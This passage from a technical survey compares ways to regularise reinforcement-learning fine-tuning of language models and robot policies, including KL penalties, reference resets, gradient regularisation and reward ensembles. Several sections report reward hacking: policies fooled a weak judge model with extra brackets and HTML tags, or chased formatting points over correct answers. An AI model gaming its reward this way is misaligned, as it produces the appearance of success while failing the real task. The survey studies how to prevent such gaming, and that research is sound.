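In practice they did better than that. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues trained small models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They reset the reference every 200 steps and measured how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset:

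| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed KL penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A weaker penalty doesn't explain these gains. For Pythia 1B, the team plotted the gold score against KL from the original model, and no fixed β matched resetting the reference. Keeping the original reference and using β/$i$ in round $i$, which has the same optimum as resetting, beat a fixed β but still did worse than resetting. In Gao's experiments, by contrast, the gold score at a given KL was the same whatever the penalty, so the path a policy takes during training may matter more than those experiments suggested.

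Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the later part of each round, after the reward levels off. The gradient spiked early in each round and then shrank. As it shrank, the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own outputs, so the next round started with a better proxy. Longer rounds generally worked better, but training with 400 steps per round took too much compute.

The reference can also move a little at a time, as an *exponential moving average* (EMA) of the policy's weights:

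$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-m)\,\theta.$$

*EMA Policy Gradient* recommends $m$ = 0.99 with an update every ten steps. The average therefore changes slowly, and the original weights still make up 74% of it after 300 steps and 37% after 1,000.

The paper's equations for the gap between policy and reference show what such a reference restrains. Suppose the reward pushes a parameter by $g$ at every step, the penalty removes a fraction $c$ of the parameter's gap from the reference, and the reference updates at every step. With a fixed reference, the policy stops moving once the gap reaches $g/c$. With a moving one, the gap settles at $g/(1-m+c)$, but the policy keeps travelling at

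$$g\,\frac{1-m}{1-m+c}$$

per step. For $m$ = 0.99 and $c$ = 0.09, that is a tenth of its unpenalised speed, for as long as training lasts. The moving reference limits the speed of drift and leaves the distance open.

On a search agent built from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the EMA reference raised average accuracy over seven question-answering datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Adding a new KL estimator raised it further to 42.3%, which was most of the improvement. The estimator calculates the KL exactly over the 32 most likely tokens at each position and samples one token to represent the rest. On maths problems, the two changes together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 50.3% to 52.8%. Both models were rewarded for correct answers, so these runs don't show what an EMA reference does when the proxy reward is flawed.

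A reference that follows the policy eventually stops protecting the original behaviour. If the policy has learned an exploit when the reference is reset, the penalty then discourages the policy from abandoning it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, describe this problem in image generators, where a reference that tracks the policy too closely lets drift accumulate and makes reward hacking worse. They keep a moving reference for the reward part of the loss and add a KL penalty towards the fixed pretrained model. They report less reward hacking, as measured by preference metrics not used in training. The same combination would be a sensible default for language models trained on a learned reward.

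### Avoiding steep parts of the reward

Ackermann and colleagues' main proposal, *gradient regularisation*, needs no reference policy. It subtracts the squared size of the gradient from the objective,

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength. The idea is that exploits are often narrow peaks in the proxy reward. A judge model might, for example, give a wrong answer full marks only when it comes with some odd formatting. Narrow peaks have steep sides. If two peaks are equally high and one is ten times narrower, its sides are about ten times as steep, which makes the penalty a hundred times as large.

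The argument from a flat optimum to an accurate proxy runs as follows:

1. The penalty steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the weights hardly reduce the reward.
2. Small changes to the weights produce slightly different outputs. At a flat optimum, similar outputs therefore seldom get very different proxy scores.
3. If the true reward varies smoothly, similar outputs deserve similar scores. A similar pair with very different proxy scores must then be a proxy error, and flat optima have fewer such pairs.

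The third step comes with a formula. Let $P$ be the probability that two of the policy's responses lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in proxy score by more than $K$. Let $L$ be the most that the true reward can change per unit of distance, with $K>L\delta$. Compared with the true reward, the proxy's extra loss when predicting preferences is at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

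where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. With $L\delta$ = 0.5 and $K$ = 3, people would prefer the better response at most 62% of the time, while the proxy predicts at least 95%. If a tenth of all pairs were like this, the extra loss would be at least 0.022 nats.

The formula shows that sharp peaks imply errors, but a reward model can also be wrong where it has no sharp peak. For example, if it adds a little reward for every extra sentence, a policy could exploit it by writing longer responses and incur little penalty. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy may have flat but wrong regions, and that their method could then encourage reward hacking. The second step also assumes a Gaussian policy, which picks a point in a continuous space and adds bell-curve noise. Language models choose discrete tokens, and it isn't clear how to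 measure the distance between two texts so that the true reward varies smoothly with it.

Calculating the penalty's gradient exactly would require second derivatives. The team approximates it with two ordinary gradients of the loss:

1. Generate responses and compute the gradient $g_1$ at the current weights.
2. Shift the weights temporarily by $\varepsilon g_1$, with ε = 0.001, and compute the gradient $g_2$ on the same responses.
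3. Restore the weights and update them using $g_1+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g_2-g_1)$.

This adds little time because it reuses the responses. In the runs on MATH problems, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each step was only about 1% slower.

The experiments covered three kinds of reward. The figures are win rates for the reward model and GSM8K accuracy for the other two, all in per cent:

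| Training reward | Qwen2.5 size | No regulariser | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge model | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, was easy to fool even though it saw the correct answer. Without a regulariser, policies learned to write extra brackets and new HTML tags, and the larger policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Gradient regularisation prevented most of this damage, but accuracy was still about eight points below the 75.7% that the same model reached with the rule-based check. In the 0.5-billion-parameter run, the gradient grew as the hacking began, so a growing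 gradient could be a useful warning sign.

The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting, and unregularised policies concentrated on the formatting. Gradient regularisation led to slightly worse formatting but better answers.

In the reward-model experiments, GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training comparisons and judged the final policies. The experiments therefore test whether a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes in imitating GPT-4.1 nano, but not whether it exploits GPT-4.1 nano's own biases. The advantage was largest with inaccurate reward models. With the most accurate of the three reward models, reference resets did slightly better.

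The setup may also have put the KL penalty at a disadvantage. The team put it in the loss, which gave worse models than a $k_1$ penalty in the reward in Shah and colleagues' experiments. For the maths runs, they reused conservative values of β and γ from the earlier experiments instead of tuning them. The collapse to 1.9% is good evidence for using some regulariser with a weak judge, but the margin between the two regularisers is less certain.

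### Protecting the reference's variety

Reverse KL rises little when a policy abandons some of the reference's common answers, so several methods use a divergence that reacts more strongly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, introduced one called DPH-RL. Before training, the reference model answers each question eight times. Questions that it usually gets right, for example six times out of eight, form a "mastered" set. The method trains on the remaining questions with an ordinary clipped reward objective and no penalty. On the mastered questions it ignores the reward and minimises only a divergence from the reference, such as forward KL:

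$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Only the second term depends on the policy, so minimising this expression is the same as supervised training on the reference model's stored answers. This trains the policy on what it could already do, and the reference model doesn't need to stay in memory. A variant uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2.

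Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and counted how often at least one of several attempts was correct. Bird was the training task's own test, Spider a related one, and the maths average covers six tests with 8 to 64 attempts per question:

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Maths average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
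| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| JS divergence | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL did about equally well on Bird but differed on other tasks. Training with reverse KL reduced maths ability more than training with no penalty did, while training with forward KL did not reduce it. ARMOR also restores the reference model's answers during training, so the two results support each other.

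Rehearsing too many questions can lower the one-attempt score. Using every question for both purposes, with JS divergence, raised the 16-attempt score on Bird to 76.6% but cut the one-attempt score to 57.4%. Rehearsing only the questions that the reference model answered correctly in all eight attempts, about 8% of the data, gave 73.5% with 16 attempts and 61.4% with one.

*EMA Policy Gradient* also found that forward KL did better than reverse KL on its search tasks, at 42.3% against 36.4%. Reverse KL reached 42.5% with an extra term that spreads probability over more tokens, so the loss of variety may matter more than the direction of the KL.

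None of these runs had a reward with a known flaw, and forward KL may be a poor defence against one. Suppose the reference exploits the reward once in a million responses, while the trained policy does so half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. Reverse KL is then 6.2 nats, but forward KL is only 0.69, because it measures how much of the reference's behaviour the policy has lost, and here the policy has lost only half. If the exploit were rarer in the reference, reverse KL would be higher still, but forward KL would barely change. For a learned reward model, a developer might want both penalties.

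### Varying β

Fan, Wei and colleagues, in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, give each response its own penalty weight,

$$\beta_0-A,$$

where $A$ is the response's advantage. Good responses get a weaker penalty and bad ones a stronger penalty. For language models they set $\beta_0$ to 0.04 and clip $A$ to between −0.04 and 0.04, so the weight ranges from 0 to 0.08. GRPO's advantages are usually much larger than 0.04, which makes this close to a switch. If one answer in a group of four is correct, it gets no penalty, while the three wrong ones get twice the normal weight.

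The weakness of this rule is that the advantage comes from the proxy, so a successful exploit has a high advantage and the rule removes the penalty where the proxy is wrong. Fan and colleagues' text experiment doesn't show whether this matters, because they measured reward with the same reward model they used in training. Their image experiments are more informative. They trained a 2-billion-parameter image generator on one measure of how well pictures match their prompts, and its scores on several other quality and preference measures rose too. On audio questions with checkable answers, their method was 76.0% accurate, compared with 74.2% for GRPO with a fixed penalty weight. Zhu and colleagues also tie the penalty's strength to the reward, but they aim to limit exploitation late in training, when rewards are high.

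Other developers change β on a schedule, but they disagree about the direction. Kakkar and colleagues lowered it from 0.005 to zero while training their database model. In *OThink-MR1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aimed to raise it so that the model would explore early and settle down later. Their text describes a steady increase, but their formula starts β at the midpoint of its range, lowers it to the minimum over the first 30% of steps, and then raises it to the maximum. On geometry problems, β goes from 0.01 to 0 and then up to 0.02.

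| Task | Model | Constant β | Scheduled β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen2-VL 2B | 30.2% | 34.4% |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Counting objects | Qwen2-VL 2B | 64.5% | 76.5% |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | 76.5% | 78.0% |

For geometry, the schedule's β averages 0.0085, close to the constant β of 0.01, which was the best of six values. The gain there probably comes from the timing of the penalty or from variation between runs, rather than from its average strength. For counting, the schedule averages about 0.066 against a constant 0.04, so the stronger penalty could account for some of the gain.

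The two schedules address different problems. Kakkar and colleagues' smaller model needed a penalty early in training because its entropy collapsed without one. Liu and colleagues worried that a strong penalty would hold back early learning and that a weak one would allow unstable changes later. Kakkar and colleagues did not compare their schedule with a constant β, as Liu and colleagues did, so a constant 0.001 might have worked just as well for their database model. Neither team tested the opposite schedule on its own task.

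Both teams relied mainly on checks for correct answers. A falling β is riskier with a learned reward model, but Ackermann and colleagues' results with β/$i$ show that it isn't always harmful even then.

### Limiting how the weights can change

A LoRA adapter adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and its rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, asked whether a low rank is enough to contain drift without a KL penalty. For a simplified model they derived, to first order,

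$$\mathrm{KL}\le\mu\,e^{\mu},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\|+\|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big),$$

where $k$ is the size of the input, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting matrices, and Δ marks their change. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the most that a matrix can stretch any input. The $\sqrt r$ appears because the overall size of a rank-$r$ matrix is at most $\sqrt r$ times its largest stretch. Other things equal, going from rank 4 to rank 64 multiplies μ by four. If μ starts at 0.1, the limit rises from 0.11 to 0.60 nats.

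The proof covers a single-layer network that learns yes-or-no labels by plain gradient descent. In a real language model, later layers can amplify a small change in an early one. The proof also assumes that $A$ and $B$ both start with random values, whereas standard LoRA starts $B$ at zero. Rottman and colleagues present the bound as a source of intuition, not a prediction.

Their experiments, which trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps, agree with the intuition. KL rose with adapter rank, and was about ten times as high at rank 64 or above as at rank 16 or below. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to accuracy when training with adapters. When all the weights of Gemma-3-1B were trained, the reward ended at 3.0 with the penalty but fell to zero without it. With a rank-16 adapter, the reward ended just below 4.0 in both cases.

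These runs used one random seed and were too short to show where drift ends up. An adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which each weight matrix can change, but not the size of the change. Wei and colleagues found that one direction per matrix captured nearly all the useful change in their maths runs, so a rank-1 adapter could have represented most of it, and perhaps a comparable exploit. Kazakov and Javat's adapter runs also collapsed, including some with a decaying learning rate. Low-rank adapters seem to slow drift at a given learning rate, but they don't remove the need to measure it.

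### Improving the reward

All the methods so far try to keep the policy away from the proxy's errors. Developers can also reduce the errors themselves. An *ensemble* scores each response with several reward models and uses the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If one model gives the exploit in the three-answer example a score of 2 and another gives it −1, using the lowest score removes the incentive to produce it. An ensemble doesn't help if all its models overrate the exploit, which is likely when they are trained on the same comparisons. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, as measured by a gold model.

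The other option is to retrain the reward model on the policy's current outputs, which helped for about three rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

A better reward and a regulariser can substitute for each other. On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient regularisation with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge matched unregularised training with a stronger 4-billion-parameter judge. The regularised run took 84 minutes and the unregularised run took 88.

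| Method | What it limits | Main cost | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference resets | Drift since the last reset | Many more training steps; less protection for original behaviour | Gold reward model, on summaries |
| EMA reference | Speed of drift | Little beyond an ordinary reference model | Accuracy on maths and search; no flawed proxy |
| Gradient regularisation | Steepness of the proxy reward, not drift | A second gradient, about 1% more time per step | Separate judge, and true accuracy under a flawed judge |
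| Forward KL or JS on mastered questions | Loss of the reference's answers | Eight answers per question before training | Accuracy on queries and maths; no flawed proxy |
| Advantage-based β | Drift on low-scoring responses | Almost none | Training reward only for text; other metrics for images |
| Falling β | Mainly early drift | A timetable to tune | Query accuracy against no penalty; gold model for β/$i$ |
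| Rising β | Mainly late drift | A timetable to tune | Accuracy against a constant β |
| Low-rank adapters | Directions of change, not distance | Less capacity at low rank | Accuracy and KL over 300 steps, one seed |
| Ensembles and refreshed reward models | Errors available to exploit | Extra models or new comparisons | Gold reward models |

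## Does keeping a robot policy near its pretrained behaviour help?

Keeping a robot policy near its pretrained behaviour often helps. A penalty for drifting from a reference policy can preserve skills that the robot hasn't yet had a chance to use, or help it learn from a better policy. The benefit usually doesn't come from protecting against a flawed reward, because many robots train on a reward that records real success, which may leave little to exploit. If the reference is a pretrained policy that behaves badly, the penalty makes it harder for the robot to improve.

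### Actions change what the robot sees next

A language model's output changes its next input in a completely predictable way, by adding a token to the text. A robot's movement changes a physical scene, and the result is harder to predict. Suppose every movement goes half a millimetre further left than the reference policy's would, and nothing corrects the error. After 80 steps, the gripper is 40 mm from where the reference policy would have put it. The camera may then show a scene unlike any in the pretraining data, where the reference policy's output is a poor guide to what the robot should do.

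The KL divergence over a whole episode is still a sum over steps, like the sum over tokens for a written response. The world responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so those probabilities cancel and only the policies' own choices remain:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{episode}}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

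The average covers only the situations $s_t$ that the trained policy reaches. If a robot has forgotten how to close a drawer but no longer gets as far as the drawer, the forgetting does not raise the average.

Rewards in robotics are often more trustworthy than in language-model training, because a simulator can check whether an object is in the right place, and a person can label each attempt as a success or a failure. A rise in such a reward is usually a real improvement, at least under the training conditions. Learned visual rewards don't have this advantage.

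### KL for tokens, Gaussians and denoising policies

How to calculate the divergence at each step depends on how the policy produces actions.

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction into actions. OpenVLA, an open model, divides the range of each part of a movement into numbered intervals and outputs the numbers as tokens. The KL at each token can then be computed exactly by summing over the possible tokens, as in text. This sum does not depend on the physical distance between actions. If the reference gives two intervals the same probability, moving the policy's probability to either one produces the same KL, even if one is a millimetre from the original action and the other is across the table.

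**Gaussians.** Many smaller robot policies output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each part of the action, then draw from that bell curve. For one dimension,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}-\frac12,$$

and independent dimensions add. With equal standard deviations, this reduces to $(\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2/2\sigma^2$. A shift of 2 mm is 0.5 nats if both policies have a standard deviation of 2 mm, but 8 nats if both have one of 0.5 mm.

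The direction of the KL divergence matters when a robot becomes more precise. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation shrinks from 2 mm to 0.5 mm, reverse KL is 0.92 nats and forward KL is 6.1 nats, so forward KL discourages precision much more strongly. *VLA-OPD* (2026), a method for training one robot policy to match another, uses reverse KL because forward KL made the student spread its probability too widely.

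Diffusion and flow policies start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Many paths can lead to the same action, so its probability is a sum over all of them, which takes too much compute to calculate.

Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, avoided the sum by treating every denoising step as a decision of its own, an idea they extended from image generators to robot control. Their method, DPPO, works like this:

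1. The robot observes situation $s$, and the policy draws pure noise $a^K$.
2. At each step, the network computes a mean $\mu_\theta(a^k,k,s)$, and the policy draws the slightly cleaner $a^{k-1}$ from a bell curve around it with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_k$.
3. The robot carries out the final action $a^0$, and only then can a reward arrive.
4. PPO adjusts the denoising steps, whose probabilities are all ordinary Gaussian ones.

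The same trick gives a KL. Two policies that start from the same noise distribution and share the same $\sigma_k$ have a path divergence of

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(a^k,k,s)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(a^k,k,s)\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right].$$

The result is very sensitive to small $\sigma_k$. The usual noise schedule ends near 0.0001, where a difference of 0.05 between the means would contribute 125,000 nats. Ren and colleagues never let $\sigma_k$ fall below 0.1 when calculating probabilities, which reduces that term to 0.125 nats. Path KLs from two systems are therefore comparable only if both use the same noise settings.

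Flow policies usually add no noise after the start, so each denoising step has no bell curve to work with. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GenPO++*, instead made the whole process reversible. Their solver carries two successive states and computes the next one from both:

$$x_{i+1}=(1-c)\,x_i+c\,x_{i-1}+(1+c)\,\Delta t\;v_\theta(x_i,t_i\mid s),$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network and $c$ a fixed number. Anyone who knows $x_{i+1}$ and $x_i$ can evaluate the network at $x_i$ and solve for $x_{i-1}$, and so work back to the starting noise. The noise has a known probability, and the correction for stretching depends only on $c$, so it cancels when two policies are compared.

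This gives the probability of a *pair* of states, of which the robot carries out only one. The KL for pairs is an upper bound on the KL for actions, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{pair})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{action})+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{other state}\mid\text{action})\big],$$

and the last term is never negative. If the pair KL is within a limit, the action KL must be too. The reverse doesn't hold, since two policies can choose identical actions by different routes. The GenPO++ team uses the bound for step divergence, not drift, to adjust the learning rate, and sets a slightly higher target on complex robots because the bound would otherwise make updates too cautious.

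### A penalty that taught OpenVLA

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) ran the most direct test of a reference penalty in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained OpenVLA on simulated manipulation tasks, using the benchmark and PPO recipe from *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). They froze the base model, which had already learned from a small set of demonstrations, and trained a low-rank adapter with PPO, rewarding task progress in the simulator.

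The reference was a second adapter, which they had trained on 2,000 expert demonstrations. They added a forward KL term to the loss,

$$\beta\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

averaged over the situations that the policy in training encountered. The weight β stayed at 0.6 for 100,000 simulator steps, then fell steadily to zero at step 300,000. From then on, PPO ran without a penalty.

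The team tested the policies in familiar conditions and in 15 changed environments. The last column covers the environments where the change affected how the robot had to carry out its actions:

| Training | Simulator steps | Familiar | Changed, average | Changed execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reference | none | 82% | 62% | 46% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% | 82% |
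| PPO started from the reference | 1 million | 87% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO plus imitation of the demonstrations | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO plus reference penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% | 79% |

With the penalty, the policy performed about as well after 1 million steps as plain PPO did after 2 million. Since the reward tracked real task progress, this shows faster learning rather than protection against a flawed proxy.

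PPO started from the base model with an untrained adapter, which was weaker than the reference. The penalty therefore moved the policy away from its starting point and towards a better policy, so it would also be misleading to call this "staying near pretrained behaviour". A better starting point alone doesn't explain the result, because PPO started from the reference without the penalty did worse, especially where execution changed. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter already fitted to demonstrations is harder for reinforcement learning to change. The comparison leaves out the standard setup for language models, which starts from the reference and also penalises departures from it.

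The results for other weights are harder to interpret. With β starting at 0.3, success was 82% in familiar conditions and 63% in changed ones. At 0.1 it was 68% and 52%, worse than with no penalty. If the benefit grew steadily with β, a weak penalty should have given a success rate between those for no penalty and a strong one. The team ran each setting with only one or two training seeds, so chance may account for part of this. Keeping β at 0.6 throughout applied five times as much total penalty over the million steps but did not improve success, which was 86% and 75%.

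### Frozen layers instead of a penalty

In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead set β to zero when fine-tuning NavDP, a pretrained diffusion policy that plans a robot's route from camera and depth images. They restrained the policy with PPO-style clipping and by freezing most of its weights. Only the last five of 16 decoder layers and the output layer, about 7% of the weights, could change.

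For each observation, the policy proposed 16 routes and GRPO compared their scores. In 11 homes the policy hadn't trained in, this training raised its success rate from 52.0% to 58.7%, or to 55.3% without clipping. Training every weight gave an average success rate of 52.0%, the same as before training, and results varied much more. On a real four-legged robot, the trained policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the original in 10 of 20, but this is too few trials to support a firm conclusion.

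Sheng and colleagues write that removing the KL penalty improved performance, and suggest that the change let the policy adjust to obstacle layouts that were rare in pretraining. But their published ablations contain no run with a penalty. The study is therefore good evidence that a policy can improve without a penalty, but it only weakly supports the claim that a penalty would have hurt performance.

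The reward here was also less direct than OpenVLA's. A hand-written formula scored each planned route against a map built from the current depth image, before the robot moved. A route could look clear on that map and still lead to a collision. The success rate was measured separately, so its rise shows that optimising the formula helped up to the chosen checkpoint.

Freezing limits which weights can change, but the frozen part can still behave differently. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, found that training one layer of the part that generates actions could match training all the transformer layers. Training that layer also altered what later, frozen layers attended to, because their inputs changed. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), freezing the vision-language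 part and training only the action part lowered peak performance, and success often declined towards zero in long runs.

Other results suggest that some robot policies need little extra protection against forgetting. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained vision-language-action models on one task after another, using low-rank adapters and GRPO. On a set of spatial tasks, plain sequential training reached an average success rate of 81.2%, and success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 points. Adding a penalty on changes to important weights cut the average to 66.1%, because the model learned the new tasks less well. The team attributes the low forgetting to combining a large pretrained model, small adapters and training on the policy's own actions. Removing any one of these increased forgetting significantly.

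### Skills that disappear before they are needed

A penalty can matter even when the reward is sound, as a Minecraft agent shows. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent had to collect logs, make planks and a crafting table, make wooden and stone tools, smelt iron and find diamonds, and it earned a reward for each item along the way.

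With a forward KL penalty towards the pretrained policy, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The team attributes this to the agent losing later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was still learning to collect wood. It had not yet received any reward for using those skills, so training did not reinforce them.

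The agents differed in more than the penalty. At the normal learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the agent without a penalty didn't learn to collect logs, so the team lowered its rate to $3\times10^{-6}$, the best of five values. The penalty had also replaced the usual bonus for varied actions, so removing it took away a source of exploration. Each setting had only one training run. The gap is large enough that a real effect is likely, but forgetting may not explain all of it.

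A high penalty weight stopped the agent from learning the task and a low one failed to protect its skills, so the team started at 0.2 and multiplied the weight by 0.9995 after each iteration, halving it about every 1,400 iterations. *MAGNIFIED* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a driving planner, which worked better with a KL weight of 0.1 than with 0, 0.3 or 0.5.

### Small corrections to a frozen model

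Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, kept the entire vision-language-action model frozen during reinforcement learning. The model proposes a short sequence of movements $\tilde a$, and a small second network, the actor, turns it into the sequence $a$ that the robot carries out. The actor minimises

$$-Q(x,a)+\beta\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2,$$

where $x$ describes the situation and $Q$ is a learned *critic*, which predicts future success. The actor has a fixed standard deviation, so the squared distance acts like the Gaussian KL with equal standard deviations, with the reference centred on the model's proposal.

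On real robots, the method made the hardest phase of some tasks up to three times as fast, and raised success at installing a screw from 20% to 65%. When the task was plugging in an Ethernet cable, setting β to zero hurt performance more than any other single change. A rival method that could choose only among actions the frozen model could generate had similar success but gained much less speed. The best policy stayed close enough to the pretrained behaviour to learn safely but still moved faster than the human demonstrations.

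This penalty may prevent a problem much closer to over-optimisation than the problems the other penalties prevent. People labelled each attempt, so the reward was sound, but the actor maximised the critic's prediction of that reward. After a few hours of practice, the critic has been trained on only a small range of movements and can be badly wrong about the rest. Without the penalty, the actor can move towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. Trying those actions on the robot produces new labels that correct the critic, but each mistake uses up a real attempt.

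A simulator can also be an imperfect proxy. Ren and colleagues trained policies to assemble furniture in simulation and then tested them on a real robot. A Gaussian policy succeeded 88% of the time in simulation but never on the robot, where it moved jerkily. Adding a loss that kept the policy close to its pretrained behaviour lowered its success rate to 53% in simulation but raised it to 50% on the robot. DPPO's diffusion policy succeeded 80% of the time on the robot without that loss. Ren and colleagues think its denoising steps keep exploration close to the demonstrated movements, so the form of the policy may partly limit how far it drifts.

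### Where is the reference any good?

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, offer the best explanation for these mixed results. They compared two penalties with the same forward KL but different situations in the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

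The left-hand version uses situations that the policy now encounters, and the right-hand one uses stored situations from pretraining.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push another object around a wall, in that order. The pretrained policy could do only the last two. With ordinary fine-tuning, the arm lost those skills while learning to hammer and ended up performing no better than one trained from scratch. The left-hand penalty failed completely because it made the arm copy a policy that had never learned to hammer. The right-hand penalty preserved the last two skills while leaving the arm free to learn the first two, and the arm completed the whole sequence 80% of the time.

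In NetHack, a dungeon game, the left-hand penalty worked best. The pretrained policy was a slightly flawed copy of a competent player, so its behaviour was worth keeping almost everywhere. Fine-tuning with the penalty raised the score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000, while fine-tuning without protection made the agent worse.

Much of the disagreement comes from how good the reference policy was and whether the agent had skills it couldn't practise until later. OpenVLA's reference was already competent at the training tasks, so copying it early on saved time. It was also worse than the final policy, particularly where execution changed, which is a good reason to remove the penalty later. The Minecraft agent had useful skills that it couldn't practise until it had learned earlier ones. NavDP differed on both counts. Its reward scored complete routes from the first update, so the robot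 could practise every essential skill from the start, and its reference was weakest in the tight spaces where the robot most needed to improve.

Clipping and frozen layers can slow the loss of an old skill, but they can't replace a KL term towards a better policy, which also supplies information about what to do. Poyarkov and colleagues used clipping and a low-rank adapter in every PPO run, and the reference penalty still helped.

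Before choosing a penalty, a developer can test the reference policy by running it from situations the robot currently reaches. If it succeeds more often than the policy in training, a temporary KL penalty in those situations makes sense. If it fails there but does well at later stages, it is better to apply the penalty to stored examples of those stages. If it does worse throughout, there is little reason to stay close to it, unless the critic or the simulator is too unreliable to trust further from the reference policy's behaviour.

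## What happens when a robot policy is optimised against a learned visual reward?

The policy can get better at its task while also becoming more likely to perform the right action on the wrong object. In the best-documented case, a robot told to open the middle drawer learned to open it more often, but it also opened the drawer above more often. The reward model's accuracy, the robot's success rate and the KL divergence from the starting policy all looked normal.

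### From images to a reward

A visual reward model takes camera frames and a written instruction, and outputs a number. It is usually a vision-language model with extra training on robot videos. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained separate models for three kinds of score:

- progress, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1;
- completion, which is 0 or 1;
- comparison, which is +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal than an earlier one, and −1 if it is further away.

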